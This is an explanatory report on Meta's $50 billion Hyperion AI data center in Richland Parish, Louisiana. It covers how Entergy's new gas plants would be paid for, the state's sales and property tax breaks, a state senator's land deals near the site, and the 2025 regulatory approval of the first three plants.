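# Meta's $50 billion expansion of its Louisiana AI data center

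## The project and how a utility charges for new power plants

On 13 July 2026, Meta announced that it would enlarge the AI data center it is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to 5 gigawatts, at a cost of more than $50 billion. The parish (Louisiana's term for a county) is a rural district of about 20,000 people in the northeast of the state. Meta had announced the project at $10 billion in December 2024, and the state's economic development secretary, Susan B. Bourgeois, noted the fivefold increase in nineteen months in Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Meta calls the AI training cluster there Hyperion, and most reporting uses that name for the whole campus. The regional electric utility plans ten new gas-fired power plants for this one customer, and much of the argument over the project is about who will pay for them.

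### An AI data center and its size in gigawatts

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Training is a long calculation in which the computers process an enormous amount of data and adjust an AI model's internal numbers a little at a time. A training cluster is many thousands of chips wired together closely enough to share one such calculation.

According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, a standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 graphics processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center. That electricity turns into heat, so builders run liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips to carry it outdoors.

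An AI data center can be far from its users because the network delay is short compared with the time a model takes to answer. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. The site does need a great deal of electricity in one place. The power supply limits how much equipment can run at once, so companies state the site's size in gigawatts. Floor area is a poor guide because one rack can draw ten times as much power as another, and a count of chips goes out of date with each new generation.

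A watt measures power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, and meters measure it in watt-hours. A 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity*. A site that drew 5 GW in every hour of the year would use 43.8 million megawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that real sites average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, which would reduce the total to between 26 and 35 million megawatt-hours. Power and energy affect the bill differently because a utility builds plants to meet the highest demand it expects but burns fuel according to the energy it generates.

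Meta's 5 GW is IT capacity, meaning the power available to the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI estimates that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20 to 50 percent, so a campus this size could need 6 to 7.5 GW in all. In a separate estimate for sites at full load, Epoch AI uses a ratio of total power to IT power of 1.4, the average of two published figures, which gives 7 GW. This is rough, since some chillers are up to twice as efficient as others.

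The ten gas plants would have a combined capacity of about 7,500 MW. That is about six times what New Orleans drew on a peak summer day a couple of years ago, which an Entergy spokesperson put at about 1,200 MW in Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center*. Meta's actual demand may turn out lower than the plants' capacity. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, a tracking page updated in late November 2026, shows no IT power in operation yet and projects 2,064 MW by the end of 2029, about two-fifths of the planned 5 GW.

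### The utility, the regulators and the critics

Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest electric utility, will supply the campus. It is a monopoly, so customers in its territory cannot switch to another electric company. The Louisiana Public Service Commission, which has five members elected to six-year terms, decides which power plants Entergy may build and what it may charge. The commission does not regulate utilities owned and run by cities, and in New Orleans the city council regulates rates. The ratepayers in this dispute are therefore Entergy Louisiana's customers elsewhere in the state, who cover the utility's approved costs through their bills.

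Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits investment and jobs, announced the expansion with Meta. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a national science advocacy group, have together opposed Entergy's plans for the plants. Earthjustice, an environmental law nonprofit, represents both groups before the commission.

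### How a regulated utility earns money

The commission says it aims to balance utilities' opportunity to earn a fair return on their investments with reliable service at reasonable rates for customers. The usual method is rate-of-return regulation. Jamison's *Rate of Return* explains that the regulator works out how much revenue a company needs to recover its appropriate costs, including the cost of its capital. Prices set on this basis protect customers from paying monopoly profits.

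For a new power plant the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The utility applies to the commission and argues that the plant would be in the public interest.
2. If the commission agrees, the utility raises the capital cost, which is the money to build the plant, from lenders and shareholders.
3. The utility asks to recover that cost through its rates. Regulators generally allow costs that the utility incurred prudently, for a plant that is "used and useful", the trade's phrase for one that actually serves customers.
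4. Customers repay the capital cost over decades, with a return on whatever they have not yet repaid.

The basic formula appears in NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a guide from the national association of state utility commissioners. In slightly simpler notation it is:

revenue requirement = r × B + O + D + T

The revenue requirement is what the utility needs to collect from customers in a year. B is the rate base, the original cost of the utility's plants and lines minus the part customers have already paid off. The authorized rate of return, r, covers the lenders' interest and the shareholders' profit. O is operation and maintenance, and T is taxes. D is depreciation, the part of the capital cost that customers pay off that year. Regulators then divide the total among households, businesses and industry. NARUC describes this step as a zero-sum game, because whatever one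 class of customer does not pay, the others must.

Operating costs and taxes go into rates without a markup. The profit comes from r × B, so a utility that wants to earn more has to enlarge its rate base. "They have to build something in order to make money," Betsy Soehren Jones, a consultant to utilities, says in *Entergy’s stock is surging after a $10 billion Meta deal* (Goldman, 2025). The return is not guaranteed. A utility that earns too little one year cannot bill customers for the shortfall and can only seek higher rates for the future, according to *What’s a Formula Rate Plan anyway?* (Alliance for Affordable Energy, 2026). Entergy Louisiana has in recent years used a formula that lets it adjust its rates annually, but in 2026 it is going through a full rate case, in which the commission examines its costs and sets new rates.

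A new plant can still benefit other customers despite the utility's incentive to build, because a large new customer also pays toward power lines and other fixed costs that the utility would have had anyway. Phillip May, Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, argues that Meta's payments will hold down other customers' bills in this way. This works only if the new customer pays at least the cost of serving it, and keeps paying for as long as those costs last.

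### A hypothetical plant whose customer leaves

Suppose a utility builds a plant for $1 billion and depreciates it equally over 30 years, and regulators allow a return of 7 percent, the figure Jones used as an illustration. Depreciation is $33.3 million a year. The return is 7 percent of the balance at the start of each year, so it shrinks as customers pay off the plant. The figures below are in millions of dollars and exclude fuel, operating costs and taxes.

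| Year | Unpaid balance at start | Depreciation | Return at 7% | Charge for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000.0 | 33.3 | 70.0 | 103.3 |
| 15 | 533.3 | 33.3 | 37.3 | 70.7 |
| 16 | 500.0 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2.3 | 35.7 |

Suppose the utility built the plant for one large customer, which pays all of these charges and leaves after year 15. By then the customer has paid $500 million of the capital cost and $805 million in returns. The $1.3 billion total is more than the plant cost to build, but half the capital cost is still unpaid. If the commission leaves the plant in the rate base, the remaining customers must pay the other $500 million, plus $280 million in returns, over the next 15 years.

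The $500 million is a stranded cost, the unpaid part of a plant's cost when the customer it was built for has gone. Who pays it depends on the contract and on the commission. *In the Dark*, a Synapse Energy Economics study of data centers in Mississippi, recommended that utilities' contracts with such customers include a minimum monthly charge, an exit fee and collateral. The customer must pay the minimum charge however little electricity it uses. This protects other customers while the contract lasts, but if the contract in the example expired after year 15, the $500 million would still be unpaid. The utility could avoid this by depreciating the plant over 15 years instead of 30, but the charge in the first year would rise from $103 million to $137 million, and the large customer might not agree to it.

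The commission could also make shareholders absorb some of the loss that would otherwise fall on other ratepayers, for instance by ruling that the plant is no longer used and useful. Paul Arbaje, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wants Entergy's shareholders to share the risk on the Meta plants, since they may earn a return of about 9.7 percent on such projects. In *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (2026), he asks the commission to make clear at the outset that shareholders will share that risk.

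If they needed the power, they would get something for their money, which in the example is a working plant at half its original cost. Drew Marsh, the chief executive of Entergy Louisiana's parent company, told Goldman that another customer could use the spare capacity, or that Entergy could retire older, less efficient plants and save its customers money. This seems reasonable for one plant but is harder to rely on for ten, because Entergy would have to find other uses, at about the same time, for capacity equal to several times the peak demand of New Orleans.

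The example's timeline is close to the real one. Earthjustice puts the lifespan of the first Meta plants at 30 years, and Meta's first power contract runs for 15 years. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that Meta had agreed to fund about half the cost of building those plants. Fifteen years of equal payments on a 30-year schedule would also cover half.

This helps explain why the two sides describe the same arrangement differently. "Meta pays its own way," a company spokesperson said in Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026). May is more exact, saying that Meta is paying the full cost of the infrastructure it needs during the 20-year term of its newer agreement. Arbaje replies that Meta has not agreed to cover all the costs. Much of the cost he means would come after the contract ends or after an early exit.

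### Fuel

Arbaje is also referring to costs that would arise while Meta is still a customer, mostly related to gas. Fuel prices change faster than regulators can set rates, so Louisiana's utilities recover fuel costs through a fuel adjustment clause, a part of the bill that they can adjust every month. Under the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *General Order* (1997), a utility recovers exactly what it spends on fuel and makes no profit on it. The clause covers fuel, its transport to the plant and other costs that depend directly on how much electricity the plant generates. Depreciation, property taxes and office salaries belong in ordinary rates. The commission limited the clause in this way partly because costs in it had traditionally received less scrutiny than costs in a rate case. The commission can still review those costs afterwards and decide whether the utility acted prudently.

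When a customer uses less electricity, the utility burns less gas, so its fuel cost falls along with the customer's payments, but its fixed costs stay the same. Suppose a utility pays a pipeline company $10 million a year to reserve space for its gas and divides this among all customers according to their use. One large customer uses half the electricity and pays $5 million. If its use drops by 60 percent and everyone else's stays the same, its share of the total falls to 29 percent and its payment to $2.9 million. The other customers then pay $7.1 million for the same pipeline space, up from $5 million.

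Arbaje says that Entergy proposes to reserve this kind of pipeline space for its new plants and recover the cost through the clause, and that Meta's minimum charge does not include this cost. Other customers could therefore pay more for the pipelines if Meta uses less electricity than it has forecast, even if it stays for the whole contract.

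## 2024: how Louisiana won a $10 billion data center

In 2006, Louisiana bought 1,440 acres of soybean, grain and corn fields at Holly Ridge, in the middle of Richland Parish, hoping that Toyota would build a factory there. Toyota did not, and for almost two decades state and local officials tried to find another company for the site, which they called Franklin Farms after the family that had sold it. Lee Brown, the parish assessor, had seen many such deals fail and was not optimistic in 2024 when another came along, a Meta data center that Entergy had brought to the state.

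### The negotiations

*The behind-the-scenes story of how Meta's $10 billion data center came to* (Riegel, 2025) reconstructs the talks from interviews with 12 participants. In January 2024, Phillip May of Entergy Louisiana heard that Meta was looking for a site in the South and invited half a dozen of its executives to New Orleans. They told him they would consider Louisiana if the state moved fast. Days later, a colleague of May's took the acting head of Louisiana Economic Development aside at a reception in Washington and told her about a big project. Entergy stood to earn a return on the power plants that such a large customer would need.

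In early February, two Meta representatives met Governor Jeff Landry at the governor's mansion. May and the speaker of the Louisiana House were also there, with a few others. Landry knew which company the representatives came from, but the speaker did not. They liked the Holly Ridge site but said they would not come unless Louisiana exempted their servers and equipment from sales tax. Louisiana had no such exemption, and its legislature could not take up tax bills in the session that began in March. Landry told the group to put a deal together and said he would get the tax break through.

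Louisiana Economic Development held its first working meeting with Meta and Entergy in March, nine months before the public announcement. May recalls three meetings a week, many lasting three or four hours. The project was code-named Sucre, French for sugar. At a meeting in the governor's office, the department's secretary, Susan Bourgeois, handed out blank nondisclosure agreements to cabinet secretaries and key legislators, and all of them signed. Brown, the assessor, signed one in early summer before he began to calculate what the tax breaks would mean.

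Landry got around the rule on tax bills by using a rebate, which lawmakers could vote on that session. Chris Turner, a Republican representative, already had House Bill 827, which would give companies a rebate on equipment for rural broadband. Turner said the speaker told him, without explaining why, that "he was going to have to hijack my bill". The revenue secretary and the speaker then rewrote the bill to cover data centers.

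Turner presented the new version to a House committee in mid-May and said Louisiana only needed to follow its neighbors. One member asked why a broadband bill now gave large tax breaks to AI data centers, and the revenue secretary answered that it would make the state more competitive. The House passed the bill 83 to 4 and the Senate 35 to 0, according to LegiScan's *LA HB827* (2024). Landry signed it on 19 June as Act 730. Turner, who was eventually told about Meta, later said the bill's supporters had been nervous because the nondisclosure agreement kept them from answering questions.

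Some lawmakers who voted for the bill now regret it. "Knowing what I know now, I would have likely voted differently," Kyle Green, who leads the House Democrats, told Mckendry (2026), in *Louisiana Democrats helped bring Meta to the state. Some regret their votes*. Denise Marcelle, one of the bill's authors, said she would have looked at it more carefully. Lawmakers could have known they were creating an open-ended tax break for data centers, because the bill's text referred openly to them and the legislature's own fiscal note called the rebate "unlimited". But most of them could not have known that one very large buyer was already waiting for it.

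The land was a smaller problem. State law barred Louisiana from selling the site without public bidding, so Mike Busada, a lawyer working on the deal, arranged a long lease, and the state promised to work on changing the law. Meta also wanted adjoining fields that the Franklin family still owned, and zoning that future parish governments could not easily undo.

The public first learned of the project in the autumn of 2024, when Entergy asked the Public Service Commission for permission to build three power plants. The customer was still unknown when Floodlight published *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* that November. Environmental groups raised their concerns at a hearing on 20 November, but Riegel writes that the deal was already done by then.

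### The announcement of December 2024

Landry and Meta announced the project at Holly Ridge on 4 December 2024. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized* sets out what they promised:

- a $10 billion data center of 4 million square feet on 2,250 acres, with construction continuing through 2030
- at least 500 permanent jobs, and 5,000 construction workers at the peak
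- more than $200 million from Meta for roads, water systems and other local infrastructure
- clean and renewable energy to match all of the electricity the site uses, including at least 1,500 MW of new renewable capacity in partnership with Entergy.

The department added an estimate of its own, that the project would create more than 1,000 indirect jobs in the region.

A company that matches its electricity use pays for as much clean energy as it consumes, though the site itself may run on power from gas. The promised 1,500 MW would not be enough. If all of it were solar, which typically generates about a quarter of its maximum output over a year, it would produce about 3.3 million megawatt-hours. A site with 2 GW of computers, roughly the size Meta planned before the 2026 expansion, would use about 12 million megawatt-hours at 70 percent of capacity, even without cooling. Most of the clean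 energy would therefore have to come from other projects, and States Newsroom's *Meta plans $10B data center with 500 jobs in NE Louisiana* (2024) noted that state officials had not explained how Meta and Entergy would match the site's use.

### The sales tax exemption

Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 730* (2024), a data center would pay sales tax on its equipment and then claim the money back once a year. Lawmakers replaced this rebate with an exemption that November, in a special session where they could take up tax bills, so the company doesn't have to advance large sums to the state and wait for refunds. The change took effect on 4 December 2024, the day of the announcement. The same act removed the older rebate for rural broadband from that part of the law.

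The main terms, which are now in Louisiana Legislature's *RS 47:305.73*, work as follows.

1. The operator swears that the project will create at least 50 permanent jobs in Louisiana and that it intends to invest at least $200 million there between July 2024 and July 2029.
2. Louisiana Economic Development certifies the data center and signs an agreement with the operator. The agreement runs for 20 years, and the department can renew it for another ten.
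3. During that time, eligible purchases are free of both state and local sales tax. They include servers, software, cooling and electrical equipment, building materials, and replacements and upgrades. Office equipment does not qualify.
4. If the operator fails to meet its obligations, the state can end the agreement, and state and local authorities can collect the tax.

Contractors and affiliated companies can use the exemption too, according to the Louisiana Department of Revenue's *Are purchases related to a data center in Louisiana exempt*. Meta planned to invest 50 times the required minimum and create ten times the required number of jobs. The law does not cap the tax break.

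### Payments in place of property tax

The second large tax break is on property. Under a payment-in-lieu-of-taxes agreement, or PILOT, a company makes negotiated payments instead of the ordinary property tax. The parish board that would have issued the agreement was defunct, so Busada asked the Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority to issue it.

For the first phase of the campus, Meta promised 300 full-time jobs by 2031 and 500 by 2035, with average pay of at least 150 percent of the state average. Meta's property tax falls by as much as 80 percent if the company meets its job and investment targets. Missing them shrinks the reduction but does not end the agreement. Meta does not have to hire local people.

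In 2026 Meta negotiated another agreement for the second phase. KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, reported its terms:

| Permanent jobs in the second phase | Property tax reduction | Meta's payment per $1 million of ordinary tax |
|---|---|---|
| 300, by 2032 | 60% | $400,000 |
| 500 | 80% | $200,000 |

These jobs must also pay at least 150 percent of the state's average salary, or about $93,000. Meta expects 1,000 permanent jobs across both phases by 2036. Grow NELA, a regional development nonprofit, earlier projected that direct local employment would level off at about 326 jobs, according to Moneywise. If that is the first phase's entire permanent workforce, Meta would pass 300 jobs there but not reach 500.

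In WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026), Bourgeois described the property tax deal as a matter between Meta and parish officials, with no state involvement in its terms. However, Louisiana Economic Development had brought in Busada, who worked on the first agreement, so the state was more closely connected to that agreement than this description suggests.

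The dollar value of either agreement is hard to estimate because the ordinary tax depends on what the assessor thinks the property is worth. Louisiana had no rules for valuing data centers when Mckendry (2026) reported, in *Louisiana weighs first tax valuation rules for data centers*, that the state was considering some. The valuation could differ a great deal depending on how quickly the assessor assumes computer chips lose value.

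Several smaller benefits add to these. The state expected Meta to join Quality Jobs, a payroll incentive that lawmakers were about to close, though Meta had not yet filed for it when the project was announced. Entergy sought an industrial property tax exemption for its power plants. Site Selection, a trade magazine, pointed out that Meta also gains from the general tax reform of late 2024, which abolished the state's franchise tax and set a flat corporate income tax of 5.5 percent.

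### What the sales tax break is worth

State officials have not said how much the exemption is worth to Meta. Most reports use an estimate of $3.3 billion by Jon Keegan of Sherwood News. According to Angelo (2026), in *Meta’s $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*, Keegan multiplied about $35 billion of graphics processors by a combined state and local sales tax rate of 9.56 percent, which gives $3.35 billion. The estimate excludes the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. The $35 billion is more than three times the project's announced cost of $10 billion, which evidently left out most of the chips.

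The 9.56 percent rate is a statewide figure from 2024 that combines a 4.45 percent state tax with an average local tax of 5.11 percent. The state tax rose to 5 percent in January 2025, which brings the total to 10.11 percent. Richland Parish's local rate may differ from the average.

Second, Meta still pays a 1 percent local sales tax on its purchases, according to *Meta’s AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* (Lake, 2026). The statute exempts data centers from all local sales tax, so the 1 percent presumably comes from a separate arrangement. Moneywise's *Some Louisiana teachers are getting $50,000 bonuses* describes it as part of a deal with the parish, which uses some of the money for its schools. The table shows how each correction changes the estimate. The last column assumes that the $35 billion was for about 2 GW of computers and that 5 GW would cost two and a half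 times as much.

| Rate Meta avoids | Tax on $35 billion of chips | Tax on $87.5 billion of chips (5 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.56% (published estimate) | $3.3 billion | $8.4 billion |
| 8.56% (after the 1% Meta pays) | $3.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 10.11% (state tax at 5%) | $3.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 9.11% (both corrections) | $3.2 billion | $8.0 billion |

The two corrections nearly cancel out, so the published figure is still a good estimate for the original campus. The figures for 5 GW are much less certain. Meta may get a better price for its chips or buy a different kind, and nobody outside the company knows when it will buy them. It will also have to replace them, because chips become outdated well within the 20 or more years that the exemption covers replacements. Replacing them all once at the same price would double the total. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that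 tracks public subsidies, told Angelo that even $3.3 billion was a conservative estimate.

Meta paid the parish $22.4 million in May 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the Pelican Institute's *For the Children?*. If that was the 1 percent tax, it covered about $2.2 billion of purchases, on which Meta avoided roughly $200 million in tax.

Louisiana's revenue department says it cannot estimate the cost of the exemption because it has no historical data. Yet in June 2026, Mckendry reported that the department's annual report on tax breaks projected a loss of $1.68 billion in state sales tax for fiscal year 2026 and $1.71 billion for 2027. At a 5 percent tax rate, that would mean about $34 billion of exempt purchases a year. The state has other large data center projects, including ones from Amazon and Anthropic, but this still seems high compared with what Meta's payment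 implies. The department's statement that it cannot estimate the cost is another reason to doubt the projection.

In 2024 the legislature's fiscal staff expected the program to cost the state at least tens of millions of dollars a year, but warned that the amount was hard to predict. The state's share of the tax on Meta's first $35 billion of chips would be $1.75 billion, or about $88 million a year over 20 years. Those chips alone could therefore bring the program's annual cost near the upper end of the tens of millions.

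### Whether Louisiana had to offer it

State officials say there would have been no Meta project to tax without the exemption. In an interview that Lake quotes, Bourgeois summarized the company's position as "If you don't have this, we will not consider your state." Busada, who helped negotiate the terms, said, "We don't want to give them a dollar more than we have to." Landry credits the state's approach with more than $150 billion in new investment since the deal.

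Critics doubt that such a profitable industry needs the help. Tarczynska calls the tax breaks "wasteful subsidies" for companies that are growing quickly anyway. The sales tax break, worth an estimated $3 billion, comes to $6 million for each of the 500 permanent jobs promised in 2024, although this ignores construction work and the project's other effects on the region. Edmond Jordan, who chairs the Legislative Black Caucus, questions whether the 2024 law brought data centers to Louisiana. In publicly explaining its choice, Meta cited infrastructure, a reliable grid and a "business-friendly climate".

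The state has a fairly strong case that it needed to offer a sales tax exemption. Meta demanded one at its first meeting with Landry, and it could have saved billions by building in Alabama, Arkansas, Mississippi or Texas, which already had similar incentives. At least 36 states now offer some tax break for data centers. But the exemption Louisiana passed was generous even compared with those in other states. Texas exempts large data centers from state sales tax if they create at least 200 jobs, while Louisiana requires only 50 and exempts them from local sales tax as well. Meta planned to create ten times Louisiana's minimum, so a stricter requirement would probably not have driven it away. The state did obtain tougher job and wage terms in the property tax agreement.

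### Tighter rules in 2026

In June 2026 Governor Landry, wanting more in return for the exemption, ordered Louisiana Economic Development to write new conditions for it within 90 days. *JML Executive Order 25 058* relies on a clause in the existing law that lets the department add conditions to its agreements, so the legislature did not have to vote again.

The department announced the new framework in late October. Data centers can now apply only by invitation, and they must make commitments in eight areas, including protection for existing utility customers, according to Baton Rouge Business Report's *Louisiana tightens data center tax breaks* (2026). *Louisiana tightens data center tax break requirements* (Mckendry, 2026) describes a 17-page application on which developers are asked to explain how they will pay for power plants and transmission lines, how much water they will use and how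 they will measure their own performance. It sets no uniform penalties for broken promises and no reporting schedule.

The Alliance for Affordable Energy objected that the department has no clear standard for judging the answers and no legal way to force a data center to comply. The department can still threaten to end the exemption, which is serious for a company with billions of dollars of chips to buy, but it would have to be willing to carry out the threat. The framework may do little to change the terms for Hyperion because it applies to developers seeking the exemption, and Meta already has one.

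### Senator Morris's land

When Mckendry reported that the state could not estimate the cost of the exemption, State Senator Jay Morris replied on social media, "The bottom line is that we are gaining revenue." Morris, a Republican from West Monroe who had voted for the tax breaks, owns or co-owns more than 2,000 acres around the site. Floodlight's *Louisiana senator helped secure Meta's largest data center* traced how his land deals overlapped with his work as a senator.

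In 2024 Morris co-sponsored a bill that, among other things, let Louisiana Economic Development lease state land. The department used this power to lease the Holly Ridge site to Meta. Four months after Meta signed the lease, Morris and his business partners, the Franklin family, paid $1.2 million for 80 acres across the street. That spring he co-sponsored and voted for a second bill, which let the department sell state land. The department later sold Meta the site for about $12 million. By early May 2025, Morris and the Franklins were digging dirt from their 80 acres for Meta's construction.

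In August 2025 the Public Service Commission approved Entergy's first three gas plants for Meta. Before the vote, Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan said publicly that Morris had contacted him in support of the plan. Four weeks later, Morris and the Franklins signed agreements to sell Entergy nearly 300 acres for one of the plants. Morris told Floodlight that Coussan could not have known about the sale "because I was under an NDA." This indicates that Morris was already dealing with Entergy when he and Coussan spoke. Coussan says they did not discuss Morris's property.

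Louisiana's ethics code requires officials with a substantial financial interest in a matter to abstain from voting on it, and to disclose the interest if they join the discussion. La Koshia Roberts, the longest-serving member of the state ethics board, told Floodlight that Morris should not have voted for the bill. Dane Ciolino, who teaches governmental ethics at Loyola University New Orleans, thinks Morris's best defense is that the laws were general, since they covered all data centers or the whole development department. But he says the legal test is whether Morris stood to gain more than others in the same general class, and he thinks someone who owned adjoining land and also sold dirt and a power plant site had a much more particular interest.

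Morris denies wrongdoing. He says that his holdings are public record, that he did not help draft the two land bills and that he did not know Meta's project needed them. He had bought his land for farming, much of it more than a decade earlier, and he and the Franklins had owned the power plant site for about 15 years. Fred Scott Franklin Jr. says Morris took no part in negotiations with Meta, and Louisiana Economic Development calls any suggestion that he improperly influenced its projects "simply incorrect".

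The 80-acre purchase came after the public announcement, so it did not require inside knowledge of Meta's plans, and the Senate passed the 2024 tax break unanimously, so it did not need Morris's support. His contact with Coussan is harder to explain, because he was urging a regulator to approve power plants while he had undisclosed business with the company that would build them. Floodlight could not establish how much he earned, because Louisiana does not require buyers and sellers to disclose land prices. Morris said his critics were free to report him to the ethics board, which he was sure "would do nothing".

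## 2025: regulators approve the first three gas plants

On 30 October 2024 Entergy Louisiana asked the Public Service Commission for permission to build three 754 MW gas plants for one customer, Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary. Their combined capacity of 2,262 MW would equal about a fifth of Entergy's existing supply in the state. All three are combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the waste heat to make steam for a second, so they generate more electricity from the same fuel than a gas turbine alone.

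Two of the plants, together called the Franklin Farms Power Station, are next to the data center in Richland Parish and should open in late 2028. The third, Waterford 5, should open by the end of 2029 at an Entergy nuclear site in St. Charles Parish, in the south of the state (Muller, 2025, *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project*). Waterford 5 can be that far from the data center because all three plants will supply the wider grid.

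Cost figures from 2025 differ because they cover different parts of the project. At a commission meeting that August, Larry Hand, an Entergy Louisiana vice president, put the three plants alone at $3.2 billion, according to a transcript from the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025). Arbaje (2025), in *Entergy Wants to Fast-Track Gas Plants for Meta Data Center*, gave at least $3.7 billion for the plants and associated infrastructure. This is roughly the plants' cost plus $550 million for a new 60-mile, 500-kilovolt transmission line between Mount Olive and Sarepta in north Louisiana. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) put Entergy's total investment at about $5 billion. That presumably includes the other lines and substations that connect the campus to the grid, since the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta, Entergy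 Move To Force Approval For 2.3 Gw A.I. Data Center* estimated transmission costs at about $2 billion.

### The 15-year contract

Most of Entergy's contract with Laidley is confidential. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, gave the fullest public description at the August meeting. Sisung said Meta's minimum charge would cover the full cost of the three plants for 15 years, including construction overruns. It would also cover the extra generating capacity Entergy has to buy to meet the rest of Meta's demand. The table combines this account with the terms in Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025).

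| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Lines and substations that connect the campus to the grid | Meta, directly |
| The three plants during the contract | Meta, through the minimum charge |
| Extra capacity that Entergy buys for Meta | Meta, through the minimum charge |
| The Mount Olive–Sarepta line | All customers, including Meta |
| Fuel and some maintenance | All customers, according to their electricity use |
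| The three plants after the contract | Meta if it renews, otherwise the other customers |

Meta pays Entergy directly for the connecting lines and substations, which cancels out their cost in Entergy's accounts. The cost never enters the rate base, so other customers do not pay it and Entergy earns no return on it.

If Meta ends the contract early, it owes a termination fee, which its parent company, Meta Platforms, guarantees. But the fee covers only the originally projected cost of the plants, while the minimum charge rises with the actual cost. The commission's staff wanted the fee to rise too. Sisung said Entergy had also asked Meta for this, but Meta had not agreed. If the plants went over budget and Meta then left early, customers could have to cover the difference, though they would still have the plants. Dana Shelton, a lawyer for the staff, hoped that both an overrun and an early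 exit were "remote possibilities".

### Full cost or half the cost

The state and Entergy said in Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana Breaks Ground on New, State-of-the-Art Generation Facilities* that Meta would pay the full cost of the infrastructure needed to connect and serve its data center. Logan Burke, who directs the Alliance for Affordable Energy, was the source of the Associated Press's figure of about half the construction cost, which appeared in a report carried by Newsday.

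Both descriptions of the plants can be true, because the contract covers only half of a 30-year repayment schedule. Hand told the commissioners that if Meta did not renew, the state would have "half paid for generators" to replace its aging plants.

At the 7 percent return used in the earlier example of a $1 billion plant, Meta would pay $1.6 billion of the $3.2 billion capital cost and about $2.6 billion in returns over 15 years. Other customers would then owe the remaining $1.6 billion plus about $0.9 billion in returns. Meta would have paid about 63 percent of all the charges, because the return is highest when a plant is new. Sisung made this point in favor of the contract.

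The real share may be somewhat lower. Hand said the contract would expire in 2041, only 12 or 13 years after the plants are due to open. Unless Meta starts paying for them before they open or pays them off faster, nearly 60 percent of the capital cost would still be unpaid when the contract ends.

Entergy's claim is harder to defend for the transmission line. Arbaje writes that Entergy acknowledges the line would not be necessary without the data center, yet all customers will pay for it from the start. Burke also told the Associated Press that Meta's commitment did not cover operation and maintenance costs. Some of these may be variable costs of servicing the plants, which Entergy can recover through the fuel clause. The public cannot check the rest without seeing the contract.

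### What happens to the plants in 2041

Witnesses for the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted a 25-year contract, which would have left much less of the cost unpaid. Hand, speaking for Entergy, doubted that Meta would spend more than $10 billion in Richland Parish and leave after 15 years. If it did, he argued, Louisiana would need the plants anyway, because by 2041 about 17,000 MW of the region's combined-cycle plants would be 30 to 40 years old and about 10,000 MW of older steam plants would be over 55.

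Those figures are for a region that includes Arkansas, Mississippi and part of Texas as well as Louisiana, so they do not show how much Entergy Louisiana would need. Its own resource plan is better evidence. Before Meta's project, Entergy had assumed it would add combined-cycle plants in 2041 and 2044 and two simpler gas turbines in 2042 and 2043. It could perhaps cancel some of these and use the plants built for Meta instead.

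Arbaje (2025) objects in *Entergy Doesn't Want Louisianans to Know* that Entergy did not support its argument with rigorous modeling. He cites testimony from the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a think tank, that the plants could become nearly worthless in the 2040s while customers still owed about half their capital cost. Given Entergy's resource plan, it seems unlikely that all three would be useless. But if gas became expensive or other sources became much cheaper, customers could be paying for plants that rarely ran. When Commissioner Davante Lewis asked about this, Sisung agreed it was possible but did not think it likely.

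### The $650 million benefit

Entergy expects Meta to save its other customers about $650 million over the 15 years by contributing to costs that all customers share, such as storm repairs. Entergy projects that Meta will lower other customers' storm charges by about 10 percent on average, and their charges for strengthening the grid by a similar amount.

This comes to about $43 million a year, but it appears not to subtract the costs that Meta adds for other customers. Assuming a 30-year life and a 7 percent return, the $550 million line would cost customers about $720 million in its first 15 years. Meta would pay part of that, so the benefit could still exceed the other customers' share. Hand's estimate at the August meeting was more modest. He expected a net change of about a dollar, up or down, in a customer's monthly bill.

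### No competitive bidding

The commission normally requires a utility to invite competing offers before building a power plant, so that the utility can compare its own plan with what other suppliers would charge. Entergy asked for an exemption. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance filed a motion against the request, arguing that Entergy had not given the credible evidence the rule requires and that bidding would probably produce cleaner, cheaper proposals.

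Hand said bidding would have added a year to a project that already needed almost a year of review and three or four years of construction. Entergy's lawyer, Skylar Rosenbloom, said the company had tested the prices in other ways. The main generating equipment came from a supplier that had beaten two others for a contract with Entergy Texas, a sister company. For the first two plants, Entergy relied on its sister company's experience to judge the construction contractor's price. Entergy held a competition for the third plant, and the winning price was slightly higher than the prices for the first two.

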